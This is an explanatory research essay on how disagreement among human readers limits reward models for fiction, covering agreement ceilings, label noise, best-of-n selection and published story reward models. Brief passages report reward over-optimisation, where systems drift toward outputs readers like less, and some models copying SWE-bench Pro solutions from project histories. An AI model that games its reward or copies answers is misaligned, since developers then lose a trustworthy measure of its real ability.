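The 53% is from *STABLEVAL* (2026), which analysed human judgments of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). That paper's human judges were mostly graduate students. *STABLEVAL* also found that annotators were unanimous about only 16.6% of responses. Unanimity is very hard to reach with about seven annotations per response, since seven independent annotators who each gave the most popular verdict 80% of the time would all agree only about 21% of the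 time.

The highest figures come from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. Two experts checked the answers with a search engine before choosing, and they agreed on 79.4% of comparisons in one set and 89.8% in another. If each model won half the time, those percentages would correspond to kappas of 0.59 and 0.80. The actual kappas are probably lower because one model probably won most of the time, as at least one set compared GPT-4-Turbo with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

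Ordinary users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, less often than the experts agreed with each other. *Chatbot Arena* attributes this gap mainly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. It attributes most of the experts' own disagreement to prompts with no correct answer, for which either response could reasonably be called better. If these explanations are right, careful checking removes the first kind of disagreement but not the second, and prompts that ask for a story would mostly produce the second kind.

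### Narrow questions and overall verdicts

The table suggests that people agree much more about narrow, checkable features than about overall worth, in science as well as in fiction. If so, the contrast between fiction and factual judgments is partly one between holistic and specific questions. But comparing separate studies can't establish this, because their raters and materials also differ. Spangher and colleagues point out that the high figures come almost entirely from trained coders who used a closed codebook, a fixed list of categories with rules for applying them.

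Studies that ask the same people both kinds of question are more informative. *PairPref* (2026), for example, tests whether AI systems apply stored information about a user in the right situations. Two annotators judged whether a stated preference was relevant in each of 400 situations and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.985. They chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies for only 62% of the situations, but this measure is stricter because a single difference counts as a mismatch. With four possible replies, the annotators could agree on each one 89% of the time and still match on only about 63% of the sets.

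Jokes provide a fairer comparison. Spangher and colleagues cite Meaney and colleagues (2021), who had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 for how offensive the texts were and 0.12 for how funny they were. Offensiveness is also a matter of judgment, but it is a narrower question than whether a joke succeeds. The texts may also have varied more in offensiveness than in humour, which would raise agreement.

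In the study of research reports, experts chose which of two reports was better overall, whatever the subject. Their kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If each report in a pair was equally likely to win, experts agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts. Agreement was higher on subjects that are easier to check, but still far below agreement on simple factual labels.

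Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement either. Reviewers judging the risk of bias in medical trials answer specific questions about how a trial was run, but their kappas were only 0.24 to 0.37. In *Effects of Online Self-Disclosure on Social Feedback During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), two researchers labelled the personal details in 50 online posts. Kappa was 1 for ethnicity, 0.69 for health information and 0.54 for gender. This small sample suggests that the 0.88 for medical conditions is near the top of the range for such labels. Even when a person's gender is a plain fact, a post may only hint at it, and annotators then have to decide whether the hint counts as disclosure.

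Raters therefore seem to need a rule for unclear cases as well as a narrow question. Researchers can write such rules for fiction. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which experts classified unreliable narrators in 817 texts with kappas of 0.71 to 0.75. But an unreliable narrator doesn't make a story good or bad, so readers who agree about the narrator can still disagree about how good the story is.

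### Tests and proofs

People can often settle technical disputes without relying on anyone's opinion. Programmers who disagree about whether a change to a program works can run the program. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can examine the disputed step, or write the proof in a formal language that a computer can check.

Experts may need procedures for settling disagreements even where a correct answer exists. Spangher and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Inglis and colleagues in which 109 mathematicians judged the same proof and disagreed about whether it was valid. A prize jury might be just as divided at first, but the mathematicians had a way to find out who was right. Readers can check whether a novel contradicts itself about a character's age, but even after correcting every such mistake, they can still disagree about whether the novel is good.

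Automatic tests also make errors. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older, flawed set. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

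Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete programs because they checked too little. Some tasks also had instructions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones. Copying may explain a few of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

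OpenAI again relied on judgment to find the broken tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. The engineers named inadequate tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter passed, so both could have missed broken ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", since a task whose tests accept bad code can still be solved.

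Programmers can show that a test is too strict by writing a program that follows the instructions but fails the test. A rule for scoring fiction is harder to refute. A critic could point to an excellent story that breaks the rule, but readers would first have to agree that the story is excellent.

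## How disagreement limits a reward signal

Stories can't be checked with tests the way programs can, so a reward model for fiction has to learn from readers' verdicts. Disagreement among readers sets a firm limit on how often any model can correctly predict the choice of a reader it has no data on. It is much less of an obstacle to learning what readers prefer on average, though it means the model needs more verdicts.

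### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a model has to predict which of two stories a reader will prefer, without any information about the reader. For a given pair, let q be the share of readers who prefer the more popular story. The model's best prediction is that story, which matches a random reader's preference with probability q. Two random readers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

Both formulas are simpler in terms of the majority's lead, d = 2q − 1, which is 0 when readers split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous:

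best accuracy on a pair = (1 + d) / 2

agreement on a pair = (1 + d²) / 2

Now take averages over all the pairs. If two readers agree on a share a of them, the average of d² is 2a − 1. Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √(2a − 1). Therefore

a ≤ agreement ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

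The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs of stories. Suppose two readers agree on 60% of pairs. At one extreme, all readers agree on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A model can match a reader's choice on all of the first group but only half of the second, for a total of 60%. At the other extreme, every pair splits readers 72 to 28. Two readers still agree about 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular story matches a reader's choice 72% of the time.

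When each label is equally common, chance agreement is one half and kappa equals 2a − 1. The table gives the ceiling for three values of kappa. Its fourth column is for a case between the extremes, in which the strength of readers' preferences is normally distributed.

| Kappa | Two readers agree | Ceiling if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if preferences are normally distributed | Ceiling if every pair is equally contested |
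|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 0.41 | 71% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| 0.56 | 78% | 78% | 84% | 87% |

When one label is more common than the other, percent agreement is a safer starting point than kappa. The MFA writers who compared human passages with prompted AI passages had a kappa of 0.41 for quality, but they mostly chose the human passage and agreed about 77% of the time, so the ceiling for their choices is between 77% and 87%.

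Both limits come from a more general problem, finding the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) proves that this error is at most the chance that two independent labels differ, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit is a classical result by Cover and Hart, which *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses to estimate how often an eavesdropper must fail to identify the websites people visit over an encrypted connection.

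### Models that agree with readers more than readers agree with each other

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the limit on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, cite an earlier review that found 20 systems exceeding this supposed limit. They also simulated two annotators who labelled items partly at random. A model trained on 1,000 of these labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. With balanced labels, a model's kappa can be as high as the square root of the annotators' kappa, which is 0.40 in this case.

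The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes gave the other one. It could lose this advantage when Richie and colleagues hid information from it that the annotators used. A reward model that can't detect irony or recognize when a plot stops making sense in the last chapter would have the same disadvantage.

### Measuring the ceiling

A developer can find the ceiling by asking many readers about each pair. In the example with 60% agreement, ten readers would be unanimous on 20% of the pairs if some pairs were uncontroversial and the rest divided readers evenly, but on only 4% if every pair divided readers 72 to 28. Three readers are too few to distinguish these cases, because all three would agree on (3a − 1)/2 of the pairs in both, where a is the rate at which two readers agree.

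Three annotators can be enough to test whether items are equally contested, provided there are more than two possible verdicts. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI-written travel plans, assumed that they were and converted an agreement of 0.717 on a three-way verdict into a ceiling of 0.839. The same assumption predicted almost exactly how often all three annotators agreed, which supports it for travel plans.

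Small panels also make the ceiling look too high if researchers compare each vote with a majority that includes it. If three readers vote by tossing coins, 75% of their votes match the majority on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. *TASTE* (2026), which collected preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, used this kind of calculation for panels of five. It reported an average annotator accuracy of 74.1%, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

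*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing the model. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the paper's rule is to suspect a mistake, such as test labels leaking into the training data, before claiming superhuman performance.

### Accuracy against a majority vote

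The agreement ceiling applies to predictions of one reader's choice. A model can score higher when researchers test it against a majority vote, because a vote removes some of the randomness in individual choices. If every pair of stories splits readers 72 to 28, a model that always picks the more popular story matches one reader 72% of the time, the majority of three readers 81%, and the majority of five 86%. But if readers are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model's accuracy stays at 60% however many people vote.

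A high score against majority votes can be a poor guide to how individual readers will react. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined models that detect toxic online comments. The models' developers reported scores of up to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a model that predicted every majority vote correctly would score only 0.73 against individual annotators' opinions.

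Gordon and colleagues estimated how often annotators contradict themselves, using repeated answers to the same question where possible, and then compared the model with the answer each person would give most often. This removed much of the error from the annotators' opinions, so the low score of 0.73 comes mainly from stable disagreement about what counts as toxic.

### The cost in data

Random error in the labels makes learning slower but does not prevent it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why, using results by Angluin and Laird. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each reader gets it wrong with the same probability η, which is less than one half. A model's rate of disagreement with the readers is then

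η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate

Better models still disagree with the readers less often than worse ones, but the differences between them shrink. If η is 0.276, a model with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with the readers on 32.1% of comparisons, and one with a true error rate of 20% disagrees on 36.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.5, and detecting it reliably takes about five times as much data.

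For a finite set of H candidate models, Diochnos shows that the following number of comparisons is enough:

m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2H / δ)

Here ε is the error rate the developer will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk of getting a worse model. If the labels are balanced, two readers with error rate η agree with a kappa of (1 − 2η)², so the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/kappa. A developer needs roughly 1.8 times as many comparisons as with error-free labels when kappa is 0.56, 2.4 times as many at 0.41, and five times at 0.2.

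No learning method can fully avoid the need for this extra data. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the data needed must grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², even if the learner uses a quantum computer.

The same factor appears when developers skip the reward model and train the writing system directly on comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimization. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the method for a given rate of random errors. They proved that the trained system falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

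1/(1 − 2η) × √(p/n)

where p is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this shortfall constant again requires n to grow with 1/(1 − 2η)². When Chowdhury and colleagues added errors to real and simulated preferences, the ordinary method got worse at high error rates, while the corrected one held up better.

These results assume that readers are equally likely to err on every pair, which is unlikely for fiction. If kappa is 0.2 because readers are unanimous about a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the others, only one comparison in five is informative, so the number of comparisons needed rises at least fivefold. The proofs also assume that each comparison has a correct answer, so they don't apply where readers simply have different tastes.

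### Limits on predicting scores

A model that perfectly predicts the shared differences between stories, but has no information about the reader, explains a fraction r of the variance in one reader's numerical scores, where r is the single-reader reliability. Its correlation with that reader's scores is therefore √r, the highest possible without information about the reader. Statisticians call this loss of correlation "attenuation".

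The professional writers who rated student stories had a single-reader reliability of 0.57, so a reward signal's correlation with one writer's ratings can be at most 0.75. The limit is 0.33 for crowdworkers' ratings of surprise in HANNA, which had a reliability of 0.11, and about 0.22 for Goodreads ratings after removing differences in leniency.

A model can correlate more strongly with the average of several readers' ratings than with one reader's, because the limit is then the square root of the panel's reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, one person's rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but averaging about 7.4 ratings per image raised the limit to 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, so disagreement among raters only partly explains why it was low.

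The correlation between two readers is r, which is lower than √r, so a model can agree with readers more than they agree with each other, as with pairwise choices. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay grading and adds that the gap is likely to widen as graders become less consistent. A developer who stops improving a reward model once it agrees with readers as well as they agree with each other may stop too early.

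### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can use a reward signal without any further training by having a system write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. If the signal and the drafts' quality are normally distributed and correlate at c, then

average gain in quality = c × average height of the best signal

with both measured in standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 16 random values from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect signal would therefore gain about 1.8 standard deviations of quality.

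Suppose the signal is one reader's score, with a reliability of 0.2, and "quality" means the readers' shared taste. The score's correlation with quality is then √0.2, or about 0.45, so the gain is about 0.8. That is slightly less than a perfect signal would gain from three drafts. The gain is relative to how much the drafts differ, so if one system's drafts are much alike, choosing among them can't improve quality much, even with a perfect signal.

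The chosen draft also scores high on everything else that affects the signal. In this example, it is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.6 above in the part of the signal unrelated to quality. With 1,000 drafts, the figures would be 1.4 and 2.9.

The part of a score unrelated to quality is harmless if it comes from a reader's passing mood, since another reader won't share it. It matters more in a reward model, which makes the same mistakes every time. If the model overvalues ornate sentences, the chosen drafts will be more ornate than average, and training the writing system on them will make its writing more ornate too.

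### Why stronger optimization can make stories worse

In the simple calculation above, quality keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, but more slowly than it should. In training, quality can fall, because the writing system learns to produce stories unlike any that readers judged.

Suppose readers' enjoyment of a story with m metaphors per page is m − m²/20, which rises until m reaches ten and then falls. If the labelled stories all have between zero and six metaphors per page, the reward model could learn that more metaphors are always better. Training on that reward would improve the stories at first, but if it pushed them to 20 metaphors per page, readers would enjoy them no more than stories with none.

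*AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained systems on preferences from human annotators and from language models imitating them. In both cases, as the systems scored higher on the reward model learned from those preferences, annotators preferred their output more often up to a point, and then less often. The paper suggests that the decline occurred partly because annotators disagreed with each other and were inconsistent in their own judgments, which made the reward model worse. In its simulations, the decline was strongest with both random errors and 13 different simulated annotators, but it also seemed to occur with random errors alone.

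Random errors in readers' labels cancel out only with enough data. With less, a reward model learns some of the errors and keeps repeating them. Collecting more comparisons reduces this problem but can't correct a bias that most of the readers share.

### Pooling many readers

A developer can train a useful reward model even if individual readers agree very little, as long as the readers share some taste and their errors are independent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of 36 of the students whose single-reader reliability was 0.10 would give a reliability of 0.8.

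A reward model can learn readers' shared preference from many stories that one person each has judged, which is usually a more efficient use of readers for training than collecting several judgments of each story. When kappa is 0.2, single judgments require five times as many pairs of stories as error-free labels would. A majority vote of three readers per pair lowers this to about 2.6 times as many pairs, but raises the total number of judgments to 7.7 times the number of error-free labels needed. Repeated judgments are more useful for the test set, where they help estimate the accuracy ceiling.

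The same trade-off arises in choosing between drafts. With a single-reader reliability of 0.2 and time for 16 readings, picking the top-rated of 16 drafts, each read once, improves quality by an average of 0.79 standard deviations over picking at random. The gain is 0.82 with eight drafts read twice each, and 0.73 with four drafts read four times each.

Pooling readers' judgments brings the reward closer to the group's shared taste, which is what most developers want from a general-purpose reward. It does not make a single unknown reader's choice easier to predict, so it does not raise the limit on how often the reward can agree with that reader.

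### The cost of reading a novel

Pooling readers' ratings is practical for short texts. At 240 words a minute, a 1,400-word story takes about six minutes to read, so 75 readings take a little over seven hours. A 90,000-word novel takes 6.25 hours, so the 75 readers needed for a reliable average of Goodreads ratings would spend about 470 hours on it. Comparing 16 drafts of a novel this way would take about 7,500 hours.

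Better readers would reduce the number of readings needed. With experienced Goodreads reviewers, 39 readings would be enough, or about 240 hours. If readers judged novels as consistently as the professional writers judged student stories, three readings would be enough, or about 19 hours. These figures are only rough guides for AI-written novels, which will need fewer readers if the drafts differ more in quality than published books do, and more if the drafts are nearly alike.

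A reader needs 12.5 hours to compare two novels, so collecting 10,000 comparisons to train a reward model would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. The same number of comparisons between 1,400-word stories would take about one year. A developer could save time by using extracts, but readers of an extract can't judge whether the plot holds together or the ending works.

### Trained readers and narrower questions

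Using trained readers raises single-reader reliability, which was 0.10 for the course-credit students and 0.57 for professional writers. If reliability rises from 0.10 to 0.57, the highest possible correlation with one reader's scores rises from 0.32 to 0.75. The average gain from choosing the draft that one reader scores highest out of 16 rises from 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations.

But these calculations treat the readers' shared taste as the quality the developer wants. If it is something else, then

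correlation between signal and intended quality = √R × v

where R is the reliability of the signal and v is the correlation between the readers' shared taste and the intended quality. Adding readers brings R closer to 1 but does not change v. For the short poems that both students and published poets rated, v was about 0.24 if the goal was to match the poets' taste. No number of such students could produce an average that correlated with the poets' shared taste at more than 0.24. A single poet's scores, with a reliability of 0.33, would correlate with it at 0.57.

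Asking readers a narrower question can raise R while lowering v. Suppose readers agree fairly well about whether a story has vivid description, with a reliability of 0.6, but vivid description correlates at only 0.5 with overall quality. The same formula then gives a correlation of 0.39 between the signal and quality, lower than the 0.45 from asking for an overall verdict with a reliability of 0.2.

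Several narrow questions together may cover more of what readers value than one alone. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues devised fourteen tests, and two experts' total scores on them correlated at 0.69. A model could therefore correlate with one expert's total at up to 0.83, at least for the mix of magazine stories and machine-written stories in that study. Rosenbusch and Korthals suggest similar checklists for novels, with questions such as whether adverbs make up less than a certain share of the words. They leave open whether the answers could approximate how much any one person enjoys a book.

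### Averaging over divided tastes

Averaging readers' scores reduces random error, but it doesn't remove differences of taste. If tastes are divided, an averaged reward can favour stories that few people dislike over ones that some people love, as in the earlier example of the bland story that everyone scored 6.5.

Pairwise comparisons can also lead a reward model to rank a story first when it is no reader's favorite. Suppose a third of readers love horror, a third love romance and a third love comedy, and each group dislikes the other two genres. Given one story in each genre and a competent story in no particular genre, every reader would rank the last one second. It would win two-thirds of the vote against each of the others, because only the readers who love that genre would vote against it. A reward model trained on these comparisons would therefore rank it first.

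How much this affects an individual reader depends on how much of the disagreement is taste. The table shows how much one reader gains, on average, when a developer chooses the best of 16 drafts for that reader. It covers the three possibilities considered earlier for stories on which two readers' scores correlate at 0.2. The gain is in standard deviations of the reader's own liking for the drafts, excluding scoring error. With a perfect signal of that liking, the reader would gain 1.8.

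| Correlation between one reader's two verdicts | Part of the disagreement that is taste | Gain from a perfect measure of shared taste | Gain from the reader's own score after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 38% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

In this example, a pooled reward chooses better for readers than their own scores from a single reading only if taste accounts for less than about 31% of the disagreement. When taste accounts for most of it, readers' own scores are a much better guide. Without repeat ratings of fiction, it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth.

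### Rewards for individual readers

A developer could instead train the reward model to predict each reader's scores separately. The limit on the model's correlation with a reader's scores would rise from the square root of the correlation between two readers' scores to the square root of the correlation between one reader's own scores when scoring the same story twice. In the middle row of the table, it would rise from 0.45 to 0.71. For pairwise choices, the limit on agreement would depend on how often readers repeat their own choices, instead of how often two readers agree.

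Fitting a reward model to individual readers does not reduce random error, and the model has to learn each reader's taste from that person's own judgments. In Higashi's study of artworks, even 100 of a person's ratings improved predictions only modestly. At 240 words per minute, one person would need 625 hours to read 100 novels of 90,000 words. Someone who has already rated that many online could supply the data without any more reading, but the ratings would mostly cover the kinds of books that person chooses to read.

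## Reward models trained on story preferences

Several research teams have trained reward models to predict which stories people prefer. Most report their model's accuracy but not how often their readers agree with one another, so the limit that reader disagreement places on accuracy is known in only a few cases.

### Votes on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more votes as better. There are 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words.

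Their most accurate model gives each story a score. Training adjusts the scores to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

In 78% of the test pairs, the model gave the higher score to the story with more votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model that Fein and colleagues did not train on these votes, picked the more-voted story in 73%.

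The 78% is not comparable with accuracy against one reader because a vote total, like a majority vote, can clearly favour a story that individual readers only slightly prefer. Suppose 1,000 people read two stories, and each has a 12% chance of voting for the first and, independently, a 9% chance of voting for the second. The first story will get more votes about 99% of the time, but only 58% of the readers who vote for just one story will vote for it. A model that always picked the first story would therefore almost always match the vote totals, but would do only a little better than chance at predicting these readers' choices.

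Vote totals also contain some luck. Many of the losing stories had close to ten votes, the minimum that Fein and colleagues accepted, and a winner could have as few as 14. Two equally popular stories that share 24 votes will split them 14 to 10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time. The maximum accuracy for predicting the winner is therefore below 100%, but nobody can calculate it from the totals, which don't show who read both stories or which one they preferred.

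The test was also easier than choosing between drafts by one system, because Fein and colleagues left out pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%. A developer comparing such drafts would face many close pairs.

### What votes measure besides quality

Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. Because the longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, they then removed pairs until shorter stories won as often as longer ones.

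The corrections for posting time and story length both made a large difference. A small model trained on pairs not corrected for posting time reached only 65% accuracy. When trained on pairs corrected for time but not length, it reached 70% and usually scored the longer story higher.

Popularity is harder to remove from the votes, which Fein and colleagues acknowledge can depend on humour, the author's reputation and how the community behaves. To see what won votes, they built a simpler model from interpretable features, which predicted 61.2% of the winners. Stories did better if they described a character's thoughts and feelings, joked about storytelling itself or had witty dialogue. They did worse if they had long explanations of an invented world, or a first-person narrator focused on their own perspective. Describing thoughts and feelings may well be a strength in most fiction, but the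 bias against first-person narration looks more like the taste of one forum.

### Labels from annotators and language models

For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) hired annotators who had studied English at university, but language models did much of the judging. The test has 1,133 groups of four stories, averaging about 3,000 words each, and the reward model has to find the best story in each group. The labels came from three procedures:

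| Groups | How the researchers chose the best story |
|---|---|
| 509 | They assumed a human-written story was best, and annotators confirmed it |
| 394 | Four language models largely agreed on a ranking, and annotators checked it |
| 230 | The language models disagreed, so annotators judged the stories themselves |

People judged the stories from scratch in only a fifth of the groups. When annotators could not decide whether the language models' ranking was right, the researchers kept it. When annotators were unsure whether the human story was best, the researchers dropped the group, removing 91 difficult cases. Xia and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, so the limit this agreement sets on a reward model's measured accuracy is unknown.

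Their best model picked the labelled story out of four 75.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the three rejected stories are equally hard to beat, the Bradley-Terry formula makes this equivalent to about 90% accuracy when choosing between two stories. This doesn't show that the model predicts readers' preferences better than the one trained on Reddit votes, because nearly half of the groups set a human story against three machine-written ones, and the language models had largely agreed about most of the others.

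Only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs were based on readers' choices, using readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website. In about 30,000, the rejected story was a human-written one that a language model had rewritten to be worse. The rest included continuations written with and without access to a human original, and pairs judged by a language model. When Xia and colleagues replaced the 6,000 reader-based pairs with machine-made ones, accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 73.9%.

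The model may also have learned a superficial sign of human writing. The stories it chose mixed very short and very long sentences more than the correct answers did. An earlier version, trained to prefer original human stories to machine-written ones, scored below 30% on the test, probably because it had learned to recognise surface differences between the two. A writing system trained on such a reward could learn to vary its sentence lengths without telling better stories.

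Xia and colleagues used their reward model to select stories but did not train a writing system with it. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators ranked them independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The new model's choice ranked below those of other reward models in fewer than 30% of cases.

### Screenwriters' choices

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a reward model and also used it to train a writing system. They collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters and added pairs on which several language models agreed. The reward model writes an analysis of both continuations before naming the better one.

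On 500 test pairs, the reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both general-purpose models. Li, Lei and colleagues don't report how many screenwriters judged each pair or how often the screenwriters agreed with each other, so 68.3% could be a modest result or close to the best possible.

For example, if the screenwriters agreed 77% of the time, as MFA writers did when comparing human passages with prompted AI ones, the ceiling would be at least 77%. If their judgments had a single-reader reliability of 0.33, the middle of the range for screenplay readers, the ceiling would be

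1/2 + arcsin(√0.33) / π = 69%

assuming normally distributed scores. The model would then have almost no room to improve. Sampling error adds about four points of uncertainty either way to its measured accuracy.

To train the writing system, the researchers had it produce several continuations for each prompt and picked one at random as a reference. The reward model compared the others with the reference, giving +1 to each one it preferred and −1 to the rest. Training then made continuations like the winners more likely. People compared the results for 300 new prompts:

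| Trained system compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system before reward training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| System trained with a less accurate reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is good evidence that an imperfect reward can improve stories. The less accurate reward model agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, and the system trained on it also used a simpler training method. In a fairer comparison that changed only the reward model, people still preferred stories from the system trained on the more accurate one, with a win rate of 62.7%. But Li, Lei and colleagues do not report how much these evaluators agreed with each other or whether they were screenwriters. If their tastes were similar to the screenwriters', other readers might like the improvement less.

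### Explanations and written criteria

It is unclear whether reward models judge stories more accurately when they explain their choices. A version of the reward model trained on screenwriters' choices that wrote an analysis did much better than one that only produced scores. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar gap on 1,800 human-checked pairs of English and Chinese texts. Standard scoring models averaged 52.7% accuracy, while models that reasoned before choosing reached 81.8%. With Reddit votes, however, a model that only named the better story was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one that gave reasons first.

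Differences in training may explain the conflict. The scoring model for Reddit votes was trained on ten times as many human-labelled pairs as Li, Lei and colleagues had. The model that gave reasons on Reddit stories was trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, whereas the Alibaba model was also trained by reinforcement learning on new pairs, with a reward for correct verdicts. Before the reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 63.1%.

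A reward that scores stories against written criteria can miss part of what readers value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected human decisions about texts in seven fields. For fiction, these included Reddit votes, follower counts, magazine selections, awards and book deals. The researchers compared models that saw only scores on explicit criteria with models trained on the full texts.

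In fiction, humour and peer review, the criteria accounted for only 61% to 85% of the preference that Spangher, Huang and colleagues could predict, compared with at least 85% in programming, mathematics, law and journalism. The criteria accounted for the least when the labels came from community votes. The remainder may not reflect literary merit, since a model trained on full texts can also learn what is fashionable. The researchers tried to remove irrelevant influences, such as the time of posting, but do not claim to have shown that the remainder is unspoken expertise.

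### Matching a human reader and reaching the ceiling

Two studies report enough about human agreement to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach with readers' judgments. In both, a model agreed with readers about as well as another reader would, but its correlation was still far below that maximum.

*COKE*, by Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Massachusetts, predicted ratings of stories from r/WritingPrompts. People rated aspects of each story, such as the ending or the characters, from one to five. Their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.17 for how sad or funny a story was and 0.37 for how heartwarming it was. These ICCs probably measure the reliability of a single reader's ratings, since two people's ratings correlated at 0.304 overall.

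To imitate a varied audience, the system generates up to 100 lists of keywords that readers might use to explain their ratings, predicts a rating from each list, and averages the predictions. These averages correlated at 0.314 with individual ratings, compared with about 0.27 for a similar model without keywords and 0.11 for GPT-4.

Joshi and colleagues describe the model's correlation of 0.314 as human-level performance because it slightly exceeds the correlation of 0.304 between two readers. But by the formula given earlier, a model could reach √0.304, or about 0.55. The model's predictions therefore explain only about a third of the variance in the readers' shared taste (0.314² / 0.304).

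The second study, by Liu and colleagues on short retellings, rewarded narrative structure instead of general quality. Of the three AI judges they tested, Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the annotators. Its ratings correlated on average at 0.44 with the median of three annotators, while one annotator's ratings correlated on average at 0.40 with the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three is steadier than a median of two.

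The table compares both systems with their ceilings. The ceilings for the retellings are approximate because they come from the reliability of an average, while the correlations use a median.

| What the model predicted | Model's correlation | Reliability of the human ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's rating of an aspect of a story | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Three annotators' view of whether a retelling is logical | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
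| Whether it is rational | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Whether it is complete | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| How fully it follows the stages of a narrative | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Human disagreement alone does not explain these results, and better models could still improve on them.

Liu and colleagues also trained three small language models on this kind of reward. They used two other AI judges for training and kept Gemini for the final test, so that the models could not learn to exploit their evaluator. Gemini judged these models' retellings more logical, rational and complete than those of models trained to copy human-written endings. People who compared a subset without knowing which model wrote each text reached similar results.

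### Predicting particular readers

Joshi and colleagues designed their system to be trained on ratings from a chosen audience, such as the judges of a competition. They tested it on only one group of annotators and did not model those people individually, so it is still unclear how well it can adapt to different audiences.

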